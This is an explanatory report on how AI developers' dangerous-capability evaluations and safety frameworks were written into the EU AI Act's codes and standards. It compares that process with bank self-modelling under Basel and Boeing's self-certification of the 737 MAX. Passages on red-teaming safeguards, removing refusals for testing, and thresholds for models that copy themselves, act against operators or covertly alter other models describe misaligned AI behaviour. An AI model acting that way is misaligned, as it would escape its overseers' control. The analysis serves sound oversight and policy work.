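# Writing company-developed evaluation methods into binding AI rules

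## How a company's test becomes a legal duty

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, breaking into computer networks, or acting against their operators' instructions. For several years this testing was voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, made it compulsory for the most capable models. The Act leaves the method almost entirely open, and the experts who have since filled in the detail drew on what the companies were already doing. Some American states instead passed laws that hold a developer to its own published safety policy.

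### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or could be made to do, and developers use the results to judge its risks. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would help an amateur plan the production of a dangerous virus. It recruits volunteers who know a little biology and divides them at random into two groups. Everyone gets the same written tasks, time limit and internet access, but only one group gets the model. Specialists then score the answers without knowing who had the model. If the group with the model averages six out of ten and the other group averages four, testers call the two-point difference the model's uplift. OpenAI ran a similar trial on GPT-4 in early 2024, with 100 participants, and found a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

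A publicly released model refuses many dangerous questions, so testers usually need a version without the refusals, or they will mistake refusal for inability. They also need good elicitation, which means using tools, careful prompting or extra training to draw out the model's full abilities. Without it, a low score isn't reassuring. Someone also has to decide, preferably before the results come in, which score counts as dangerous and how to respond, such as with stronger filters, tighter security or a delayed release. Developers record those decisions in a company framework, a written policy that ties test results to safeguards and release decisions.

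The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists uplift trials as one kind of evaluation, along with question sets, standard benchmarks, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and proxy tests for subjects where the real material is restricted.

Companies had such tests before governments did, mostly for practical reasons. Nobody else had the models before release, the versions without refusals, or the engineers who knew how to get the most out of them. The companies also had to make their own decision at every launch, because no regulator made it for them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced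 models, in November 2023, two months after the AI company Anthropic published its first framework. When officials had to describe a competent test in writing, most of the worked examples came from the companies they meant to regulate.

### The AI Act's two tracks

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that people build with them. If a software firm adapts a language model to sort job applications, the company that trained the model is responsible for it under one set of rules, and the software firm is responsible for the recruitment product under another.

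Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market (a "provider") to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", the class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

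Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including documented adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The duty is binding, but its content is almost undefined. No official European standard for testing such models existed when legislators wrote it, and the Act doesn't define "state of the art". Whoever supplies the protocols therefore determines much of what the duty requires in practice.

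The other track covers high-risk AI systems, where the concern is how a particular use affects people's safety or rights. The law firm Shumaker's client note *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists recruitment, credit scoring and border control as examples, along with AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, toys and vehicles. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach adequate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties were to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. They did so partly because the technical standards were late, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law.

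The kind of tests for dangerous abilities that AI companies invented fall almost entirely under the model track, while the standards now being prepared are for the high-risk track. This mismatch determines how much legal force a company's method can gain today.

### From company policy to statute

A testing method's legal weight depends on the kind of text that contains it. A method in a company's own framework has very little, because the company can rewrite the framework at any time and risks mainly its reputation if it breaks a promise, unless the promise also misled customers or investors.

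A public pledge is harder to withdraw quietly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. The governments and companies agreed on the wording, so no single firm could edit it. But each firm wrote its own thresholds, and neither government could fine a company that breached them.

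A company's evaluation method first gains an official role in proving compliance with the law when it is written into a code of practice under Article 56. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organises the drafting and invites providers, academics and civil society groups to take part. For the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code), the AI Office had independent experts write the text. The Commission then assesses whether the text covers Articles 53 and 55, and under the July 2026 amendment it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Signing is voluntary. A signatory cannot change the text on its own, since an update needs another round of drafting and assessment. Departing from a measure does not in itself break the Act, but the signatory can no longer cite the Code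 as proof of compliance on that matter, and the Commission can pursue it for any breach of the underlying article.

Until July 2026, the earlier text of Article 56(6), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the control of a committee of member states. The Act never specified what effect general validity would have. On one plausible reading, the code would have become the only accepted way to comply, even for companies that had not signed it.

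Parliament and the member states deleted that step in the July 2026 amendment, reasoning that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. Under paragraph 9 of *Article 56*, the Commission may still impose common rules of its own if a code cannot be finished or fails its assessment. Since the Code has passed its assessment, the Commission would have to find it inadequate before using that power. It has no simple way to make an unwilling company follow an adequate code.

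Harmonised standards have much more force. The Commission starts the process with a formal request to the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards, experts from industry, academia and society join through their national standards bodies and write the text, while Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Revisions go through the same process, so neither a company nor the Commission can amend a standard alone.

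Listing a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless they can show otherwise. Some product laws also let manufacturers avoid an outside inspection by following standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), manufacturers keep that option only if they also apply harmonised standards, or their official substitute, for all the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. A company may lawfully ignore a standard, but it must then prove compliance by other means.

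The official substitute for a standard is a common specification under Article 41. The Commission writes it by implementing act when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and no listed standard is expected. The Commission can also amend it, and must repeal it once a listed standard covers the same requirements. Complying with a common specification gives a company the same presumption of conformity as complying with a listed standard. A company that uses its own solution instead must justify it as at least equivalent, which is stricter than what the Act requires of companies that depart from a standard.

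No harmonised standard or common specification is currently available for the tests in Article 55. The Commission lists requests for standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity, and all of them concern high-risk systems. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models requires a request for such models, and Article 41 allows a common specification only after a request has failed. The Code was meant to serve until a standard was ready, and for now it is the most authoritative detailed text that developers of these models can follow.

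Statute is the only one of these texts that binds every company within its scope. In the EU, it is written by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and only they can change it, on a proposal from the Commission. A provider that breaches Article 53 or 55 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European legislators first enacted a general duty to evaluate models, and drafters then looked to existing practice to specify what the duty required. California's 2025 law does without the intermediate texts. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company's own policy sets the terms of its legal obligation.

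### What signing the Code gives

Under the Act, signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, though commentators sometimes say it does. Article 53(4), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, allows providers to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. The next sentence grants the presumption of conformity for compliance with harmonised standards. Paragraph 2 of *Article 55* draws the same distinction for models with systemic risk. If the legislators had wanted codes and standards to have the same effect, they could have used the same wording for both.

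Recital 41 of the July 2026 amending regulation (EUR-Lex) describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital creates no duties by itself, but this one is consistent with the articles it explains. The Code's objectives, written a year earlier, already stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The difference would matter most in a dispute over a weak test. A signatory might follow every measure in the Code and report that its model cannot plan a serious cyberattack, but be wrong because its testers elicited the model poorly. If the company had followed a listed standard covering that test, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption in the company's favour. Under the Code, adherence is good evidence that the company did its duty, but the Commission can weigh it against other evidence. The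 Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what Article 55 requires.

Companies that sign the Code still have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has also committed to focusing on whether signatories follow the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. If a company's existing practice resembles the Code, much of the work is matching its own documents to the Code's text. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work corresponds to the Code.

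A provider that opts out of a chapter of the Code loses the benefit of signing for that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can use the Code to show that it meets Article 55 but has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately.

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the Act, but it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. For a model with systemic risk, this means showing that the company's own evaluations, risk assessments and safeguards satisfy Article 55. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. A company that declines to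 sign the voluntary Code will therefore probably still be assessed against it.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because the providers' own criteria still partly determine what compliance and safety mean. Regulators who adopt company methods gain expertise in testing that they could hardly have built alone in the time they had. It is unclear whether that gain justifies the risk of fixing in law methods that may be too weak to find the dangers they are meant to detect.

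## Earlier cases in banking and aviation, 1996–2020

Regulators in banking and aviation have relied on the methods and staff of the firms they supervise. From 1996, bank supervisors let large banks calculate part of their own safety margin. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the design work on Boeing aircraft. In both cases, regulators gained expertise they lacked but later had to change their rules after serious failures.

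### Banks' own risk models

A bank's capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose money. Banks usually want to hold less capital than supervisors want them to. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum requirements that its members write into national rules.

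In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of loss when share prices, interest rates or exchange rates move. Large banks already had computer models for measuring this risk and asked to use them instead. The Committee agreed, provided that the models met common criteria (Basel Committee, *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks*, 1996).

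Each model had to estimate value at risk, which the Committee defined as the loss that a bank's current holdings would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of exceeding over ten trading days. The Committee also required the models to use at least a year of past price data. Suppose a bank expects to lose no more than €10 million on 99 days out of 100. It could convert this one-day figure to a ten-day figure by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives about €32 million. Its capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's ten-day figure and three times the average ten-day figure over the past sixty business days. If the estimate held steady, the bank would need about €95 million.

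Banks complained that the multiplier of three was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee kept it because losses can build up over a long period and because the models had known weaknesses. For example, extreme price movements happen more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, and models "cannot adequately capture event risk" in exceptional markets. The *Overview* gives good reasons for having a multiplier but no calculation for setting it at three.

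The banks won other concessions. They could count offsetting movements between markets such as shares and currencies, which lowers the estimated risk. The Committee initially set a floor for the part of the calculation covering risk specific to individual securities, at half of what the standard formula would require. It dropped that floor in September 1997, about three months before the deadline for applying the new rules.

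### Checking the models against daily losses

Supervisors also needed a way to detect risk models that underestimated losses. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes a test adapted from one that many banks already used. Every quarter, the bank reviews about 250 past trading days and counts what the Committee calls exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its model had estimated. The test uses one-day estimates because a bank's holdings change too much over ten days for a fair comparison.

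A correct model should produce exceptions on 1% of days, an average of 2.5 in 250, but the count will vary by chance. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more.

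The Committee divided the results into three zones. The last three columns show how often models of different quality would fall into each.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model (covers 99% of days) | Model covers 98% | Model covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

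In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, whereas a presumption of conformity under EU law puts it on the authorities. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier almost automatically, and the bank must start improving its model. Supervisors can also forbid a bank to use a seriously defective model.

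The test distinguishes poorly between good and mediocre models. A model that covers 98% of days has a 44% chance of a green result. A model that covers 97% also passes sometimes, even though its estimates would have to rise by nearly 25% to meet the required standard, assuming daily results follow a normal distribution. The Committee acknowledged that no cut-off would catch most bad models without also penalising many good ones. It still preferred an imperfect numerical rule to relying entirely on supervisors' judgement.

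The larger problem was that both the models and the backtest relied on recent data. The Basel Committee had warned in 1996 that a short data period could give a very low measure of risk if it fell in an unusually calm stretch. Despite about ten years of daily checks before the financial crisis, the market-risk rules required too little capital for conditions absent from the recent data. The Committee reported in July 2009 that most banks' trading losses during the crisis were far above the minimum capital required. It told banks to calculate a second value at risk from a year of heavy losses and to hold capital against that too.

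### Different answers for the same portfolio

The backtest checked each bank's model against the bank's own trading record. To compare banks with one another, supervisors gave them identical hypothetical portfolios and asked for their models' results. The Committee had prepared for this in 1996 by requiring every bank that used its own model to be able to evaluate a test portfolio.

Fifteen banks took part in the first exercise, which the Basel Committee (2013) published in January 2013. The second, in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), covered 17 banks in nine jurisdictions. Capital requirements for the largest combined portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Some supervisors had set higher multipliers than others, but setting every multiplier to three did not change that range. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard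 deviation was between 24% and 30% of the average.

Most of the variation came from choices that the rules allowed, such as how many years of price data to use. When the Committee recalculated value at risk with three of these choices made the same for every bank, the variation fell by about a third. The Committee did not try to decide which banks were right. It also wanted some diversity in banks' models, since the financial system could become less stable if every bank modelled risk in the same way. Because the portfolios were hypothetical, the results may vary more than they would in practice.

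These results therefore don't prove that banks gamed the rules, since a bank could reach a low figure honestly. But the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have an incentive to minimise their measured risk when their own models determine their capital requirements. If several methods are permitted and a bank picks one that lowers its requirement, a supervisor can't easily tell whether it did so for that reason or because it thought the method was best.

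The Basel Committee's main response was an output floor, adopted in December 2017. Banks calculate capital as a share of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Under the floor, the total a bank uses cannot be less than 72.5% of the total from the supervisors' standard formulas, even if its own models give a lower figure. If the formulas give €100 billion and the models €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. Its *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) set out a five-year phase-in from 2022, and the pandemic later delayed the start by a year.

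A floor helps only if it is independent of the models it constrains. In the 2013 exercise, the Committee found that one existing floor, for complex credit products, varied more between banks than any modelled figure, because banks calculated it from their own estimates of default. The output floor avoids much of this problem because it relies on the standard formulas, which supervisors had kept alongside the models since 1996.

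### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Under its arrangement with the FAA, Boeing supplied many of the people who judged whether its aircraft met the agency's regulations, whereas banks supplied a method for measuring risk.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and American law lets it authorise private individuals and organisations to do certification work for it. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing selects qualified employees to act as the FAA's representatives. Boeing proposes how it will show that each part of the design meets the regulations, and the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. For the delegated findings, the representatives review and approve the tests and analyses on the agency's behalf. The FAA then certifies the aircraft. An FAA office supervises the representatives, but Boeing pays them. During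 the 737 MAX programme, the lead administrator of the representatives' unit was a Boeing vice president, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings repeatedly triggered the software on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

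After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had assumed, for example, that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten and described the result as catastrophic. According to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Boeing withheld that result from the FAA. The investigators also found that Boeing's authorised representatives had failed several times to pass important safety information to the agency. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this "conflicted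 representation" among the report's five main factors.

Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, had reached a similar view of the FAA's role in October 2019. It found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's certification plans for the system.

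Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that, if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice within five months, the regulatory system was flawed. That seems right, but it doesn't prove that delegation caused the crashes, since FAA engineers might have accepted the same assumptions. The withheld simulator result is stronger evidence, because the FAA could not question a test it didn't know about.

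Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which company employees may represent the agency. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the government was still short of engineers.

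### Checking a test for rare harm

Banks and their supervisors can check risk models against a new result every trading day. Air accidents are much rarer, but investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and work out the cause. A test of whether an AI model could help someone kill thousands of people has no comparable record of outcomes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the test.

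A developer might conclude that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of contributing to such a catastrophe when the true chance is one in a hundred. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% under the developer's estimate and about 90% under the true figure, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from ten such years about which figure is correct. Ruling out a yearly risk above one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, even if the model and the world stayed the same.

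Bank supervisors have become more sceptical of models where losses are rare. The 2017 reforms stopped banks from using their own models for operational risk, which covers fraud, misconduct fines and system failures, because such losses are hard to predict. They also restricted models for loans that seldom default. In March 2026 the American agencies proposed going further. Mondaq's legal analysis, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, explains that the largest banks would stop using their own models for credit and operational risk but keep them for market risk, where frequent data allow better calibration. Even for market risk, supervisors would have a standard formula to fall back on, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

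Regulators can still check parts of an AI evaluation without waiting for a disaster. They could give several teams the same AI model, as the Basel Committee gave banks the same portfolios, and see whether the teams reach similar conclusions. They could also have a second team try harder to draw out a dangerous ability that the developer didn't find. These checks can expose a bad measurement, much as the simulator exposed a bad assumption about pilots, but they can't show how often a dangerous ability would lead to a catastrophe.

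The checks also depend on access to information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the poor record in other industries of companies "checking their own homework". They propose independent auditors with secure access to confidential information about AI developers' models, training and internal decisions. This access would make it harder for a developer to withhold an awkward test result, as Boeing did. But the auditors would have no better data on past catastrophes than developers have to test their predictions against.

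## The companies write their own methods, 2023–2024

When bank supervisors accepted the banks' own risk models in 1996, they already had a standard formula to compare them with. In 2023 no government had anything comparable for dangerous abilities in AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each wrote their own procedure between September 2023 and May 2024. METR, a small non-profit evaluator, had worked out much of the basic idea. The three documents differ in terminology and in how firmly they commit the companies, but they describe nearly the same procedure.

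### METR and the first three frameworks

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California. It tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. It also developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, under which a developer commits to stop if its models' abilities outgrow its safeguards.

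Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals, an outside evaluator, for "substantial advice and collaboration". ARC Evals published its own general outline a few days later. The method therefore came partly from outside the companies, but ARC Evals needed their cooperation to see unreleased models.

Anthropic borrowed the structure of its policy from American biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs. It placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused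 directly by the model. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024. The framework listed seven "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards might pose a severe risk, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024).

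### One biological threshold, step by step

The procedure starts with a threat scenario and ends with a release decision. The "high" level for CBRN threats in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a good example because OpenAI described nearly every step.

It begins with a threat scenario, a specific way a model could lead to great harm. In this case, a person with only basic scientific training uses a chatbot to make a weapon. OpenAI worried most about biological and chemical weapons because their materials are easier to get than those for nuclear weapons.

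The company then turns the scenario into a capability threshold. OpenAI would rate a model high if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a CBRN threat. A model would also be rated high if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat. Helping experts create a known threat would earn only a medium rating, while helping people with no training would earn a critical one.

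A test is supposed to show whether the model has crossed the threshold. In OpenAI's sample scorecard, undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for developing a biological agent from the second-highest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's three priority categories. Some students have a search engine, and others have a search engine and GPT. If the second group does no better in accuracy, completeness and innovation, the result supports a low rating. The scorecard gives the two success rates as placeholders, "X% vs X%". OpenAI presented the scorecard as an illustration and never stated how big a difference would mean a medium or high rating.

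To elicit a model's abilities, OpenAI promised to test the "worst known case", meaning a model without safeguards, using tailored prompts and extra training for the particular misuse. Anthropic set a more exact rule, under which a model belonged in ASL-3 if it could reach the threshold after further work costing less than 1% of its original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. Anthropic expected that someone who stole a model could train away its refusals for less than this, so it ignored refusals when rating the model's underlying ability.

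The next element was a safety margin, because a model may keep improving between tests. The companies measured the gap between tests in effective compute, which counts better training methods as additional computing power. OpenAI promised to test again whenever effective compute more than doubled and to forecast future risk levels, but it set no numerical margin.

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A test at 99 units might find nothing, but the next test, at 396, would give the warning while compute could still grow by about half before reaching 600. This works only if abilities rise fairly smoothly with compute and the designers know how a weaker model's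 score predicts a stronger model's behaviour. Anthropic also planned tests every three months, since better tools and prompts can improve a model after training.

Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's intended margin was also at least sixfold. If the margin were exactly sixfold, a model would in the worst case reach the danger level by the next test, leaving no time to prepare.

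The sixth step is to add safeguards. If a model was rated high, or OpenAI forecast that it would be, the company promised stronger security for the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. OpenAI also listed measures for the released product, such as training the model to refuse, removing dangerous material from its training data and limiting access to trusted users. It would then repeat the tests on the protected model and give it a second rating. In the biological example, the students would have to get much less help from the protected version.

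OpenAI would release a model only if its second rating, given with safeguards in place, was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or below. The Preparedness team runs the tests and reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can act without waiting for the advisory group.

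The weak point in this sequence is the link between the threshold and the test. OpenAI defined "high" by a person's ability to create a weapon, but its sample test measures written instructions. Somebody has to judge how much better the instructions must be before a person could realistically create a weapon, and OpenAI kept that judgement for itself.

### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the cheapest tests. One of OpenAI's sample cyber tests used difficult multiple-choice questions, which its staff would draw from reports by professional security testers, and compared the model's score with a human score. Such a test is easy to repeat on every new model, but it measures only knowledge, and an attacker also needs to carry out a plan and recover from mistakes. A model may also do well because the answers were in its training data. Anthropic suggested using simple question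 sets as a first filter and running harder tests only on models that did well. This saves money, but a model that fails the filter for an unimportant reason never gets the harder tests.

In agent tasks, the model has to complete a job on a computer. Anthropic's five sample tasks for ASL-3 included finding a security flaw in a test server and secretly altering the behaviour of another language model. Each was meant to take a human specialist two to eight hours. The model got ten tries at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try, and passed if it succeeded once. It would reach the threshold by passing half the tasks, which in practice meant three of the five.

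These pass marks are strict, and they are the most precise in the three original frameworks. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that developers can usually improve a model that succeeds occasionally until it succeeds most of the time. However, it described the five tasks as placeholders, and they covered only autonomy. Anthropic had no published pass mark for biological weapons.

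A success in an agent task is strong evidence that the model can do that task, but a failure may be caused by the software around the model. Anthropic therefore wanted a person to read the records and find out why the model had failed. The tasks are also simpler than the real world in some respects. For example, Anthropic gave the model a funded cloud-computing account because it did not want to test whether the model could get past checks designed to keep out bots.

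Anthropic required red-teaming before it released an ASL-3 model, with leading experts spending at least "many dozens of hours" on each subject. The experts would attack the finished product with its safeguards working, and the model would pass only if they failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. A pass would show only that these experts found no way past the safeguards in the time they had. Anthropic added that a model might never pass if the company released its weights, since users could then remove the safeguards.

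Human uplift studies, such as OpenAI's comparison of students with and without GPT-4, come closest to measuring the real danger. They are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small. OpenAI's trial studied 50 experts and 50 students separately, so each comparison had about 25 people with the model and 25 without. If 20% of people could write a usable plan without a model and 40% could with one, a comparison of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time. Volunteers may also try less hard than a real attacker, and a good written plan doesn't prove that its author could follow it in a laboratory.

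A company can partly make up for the limits of one kind of test by using several. But someone still has to interpret the results, particularly when the model does well on questions and the uplift study finds no uplift.

### Where the companies differed

The original frameworks varied most in what would happen if the safeguards were late.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
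|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every 4× increase in effective compute and every 3 months | As often as needed, including after every increase above 2× | Aim of every 6× increase and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium, no further development above high | Pause release or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests |
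| Final say | Board approves changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust | Chief executive decides, board can reverse | No named decision-maker |
| Outside checks | Early sketch of audits for ASL-4 | Audits at a frequency that the company chooses | Role for outsiders still under study |

Google DeepMind committed to the least. Its framework described five levels of security and four levels of protection for released models, but the company had not yet decided which levels each dangerous ability would require. It planned to put the framework into practice by early 2025 and left the risk of models acting against their operators for a later version.

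Anthropic made the firmest promise to stop training, but if it concluded that a test that gave a warning was too cautious, it could write a new test, update the policy and resume. Some provision like this is reasonable because early tests will produce false alarms. However, it lets the company that wants to continue training decide whether an alarm was false. The policy requires the board to approve the change, which is some protection, though the board belongs to the same company.

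The companies also chose different dangers to cover. Only OpenAI included persuasion. Google DeepMind had a separate threshold for models that could speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenAI treated AI research as part of autonomy. Anthropic's first priority was biological weapons, but it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem.

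Anthropic measured a model's added risk against what people could already learn from sources such as textbooks and search engines. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. Otherwise, each company could have used the others' risky models to justify its own. Some companies later qualified this position with clauses about rivals' releases.

Outside readers mostly welcomed the documents but doubted that they would bind anyone. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds were too high and warned that it depended on the company honouring its spirit. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, sorts the criticism of company policies into complaints that they are too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify from outside. He cites British government guidance, which recommended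 thresholds precise enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them. OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" doesn't meet that standard, because two competent scientists could see the same uplift result and disagree about whether it was meaningful.

The companies had some excuse for being vague, because they were writing about models that did not exist yet, and an exact number with no science behind it could have been worse than no number. The vagueness matters more once a regulator relies on the documents, because a company can hardly breach a threshold that only it can interpret.

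### From private policy to public pledge

Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. At the summit, sixteen companies signed a pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The pledge extended the procedure well beyond the three firms that had written it down.

Besides publishing frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, the companies promised to assess the risks of their models and explain how they would choose safeguards. They also promised not to develop or release a model if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds. Pistillo notes that the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He also describes a similar pledge by seventeen Chinese developers to set "realistic" risk baselines and manage risk throughout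 development and use.

The Seoul text specified no test, pass mark or safety margin. A signatory could meet the commitment by publishing a threshold so high that none of its models would come near it. Still, the pledge gave outsiders a list to check against, and a company without a framework in February 2025 would have to explain why.

Later in 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared passages from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, grouped by theme. Shared themes included capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards for released models, conditions for stopping development or release, eliciting models' full capabilities, the timing of tests, and accountability. METR also mentioned a fourth company, Magic, which had promised not to release advanced coding models without first testing them for dangerous abilities.

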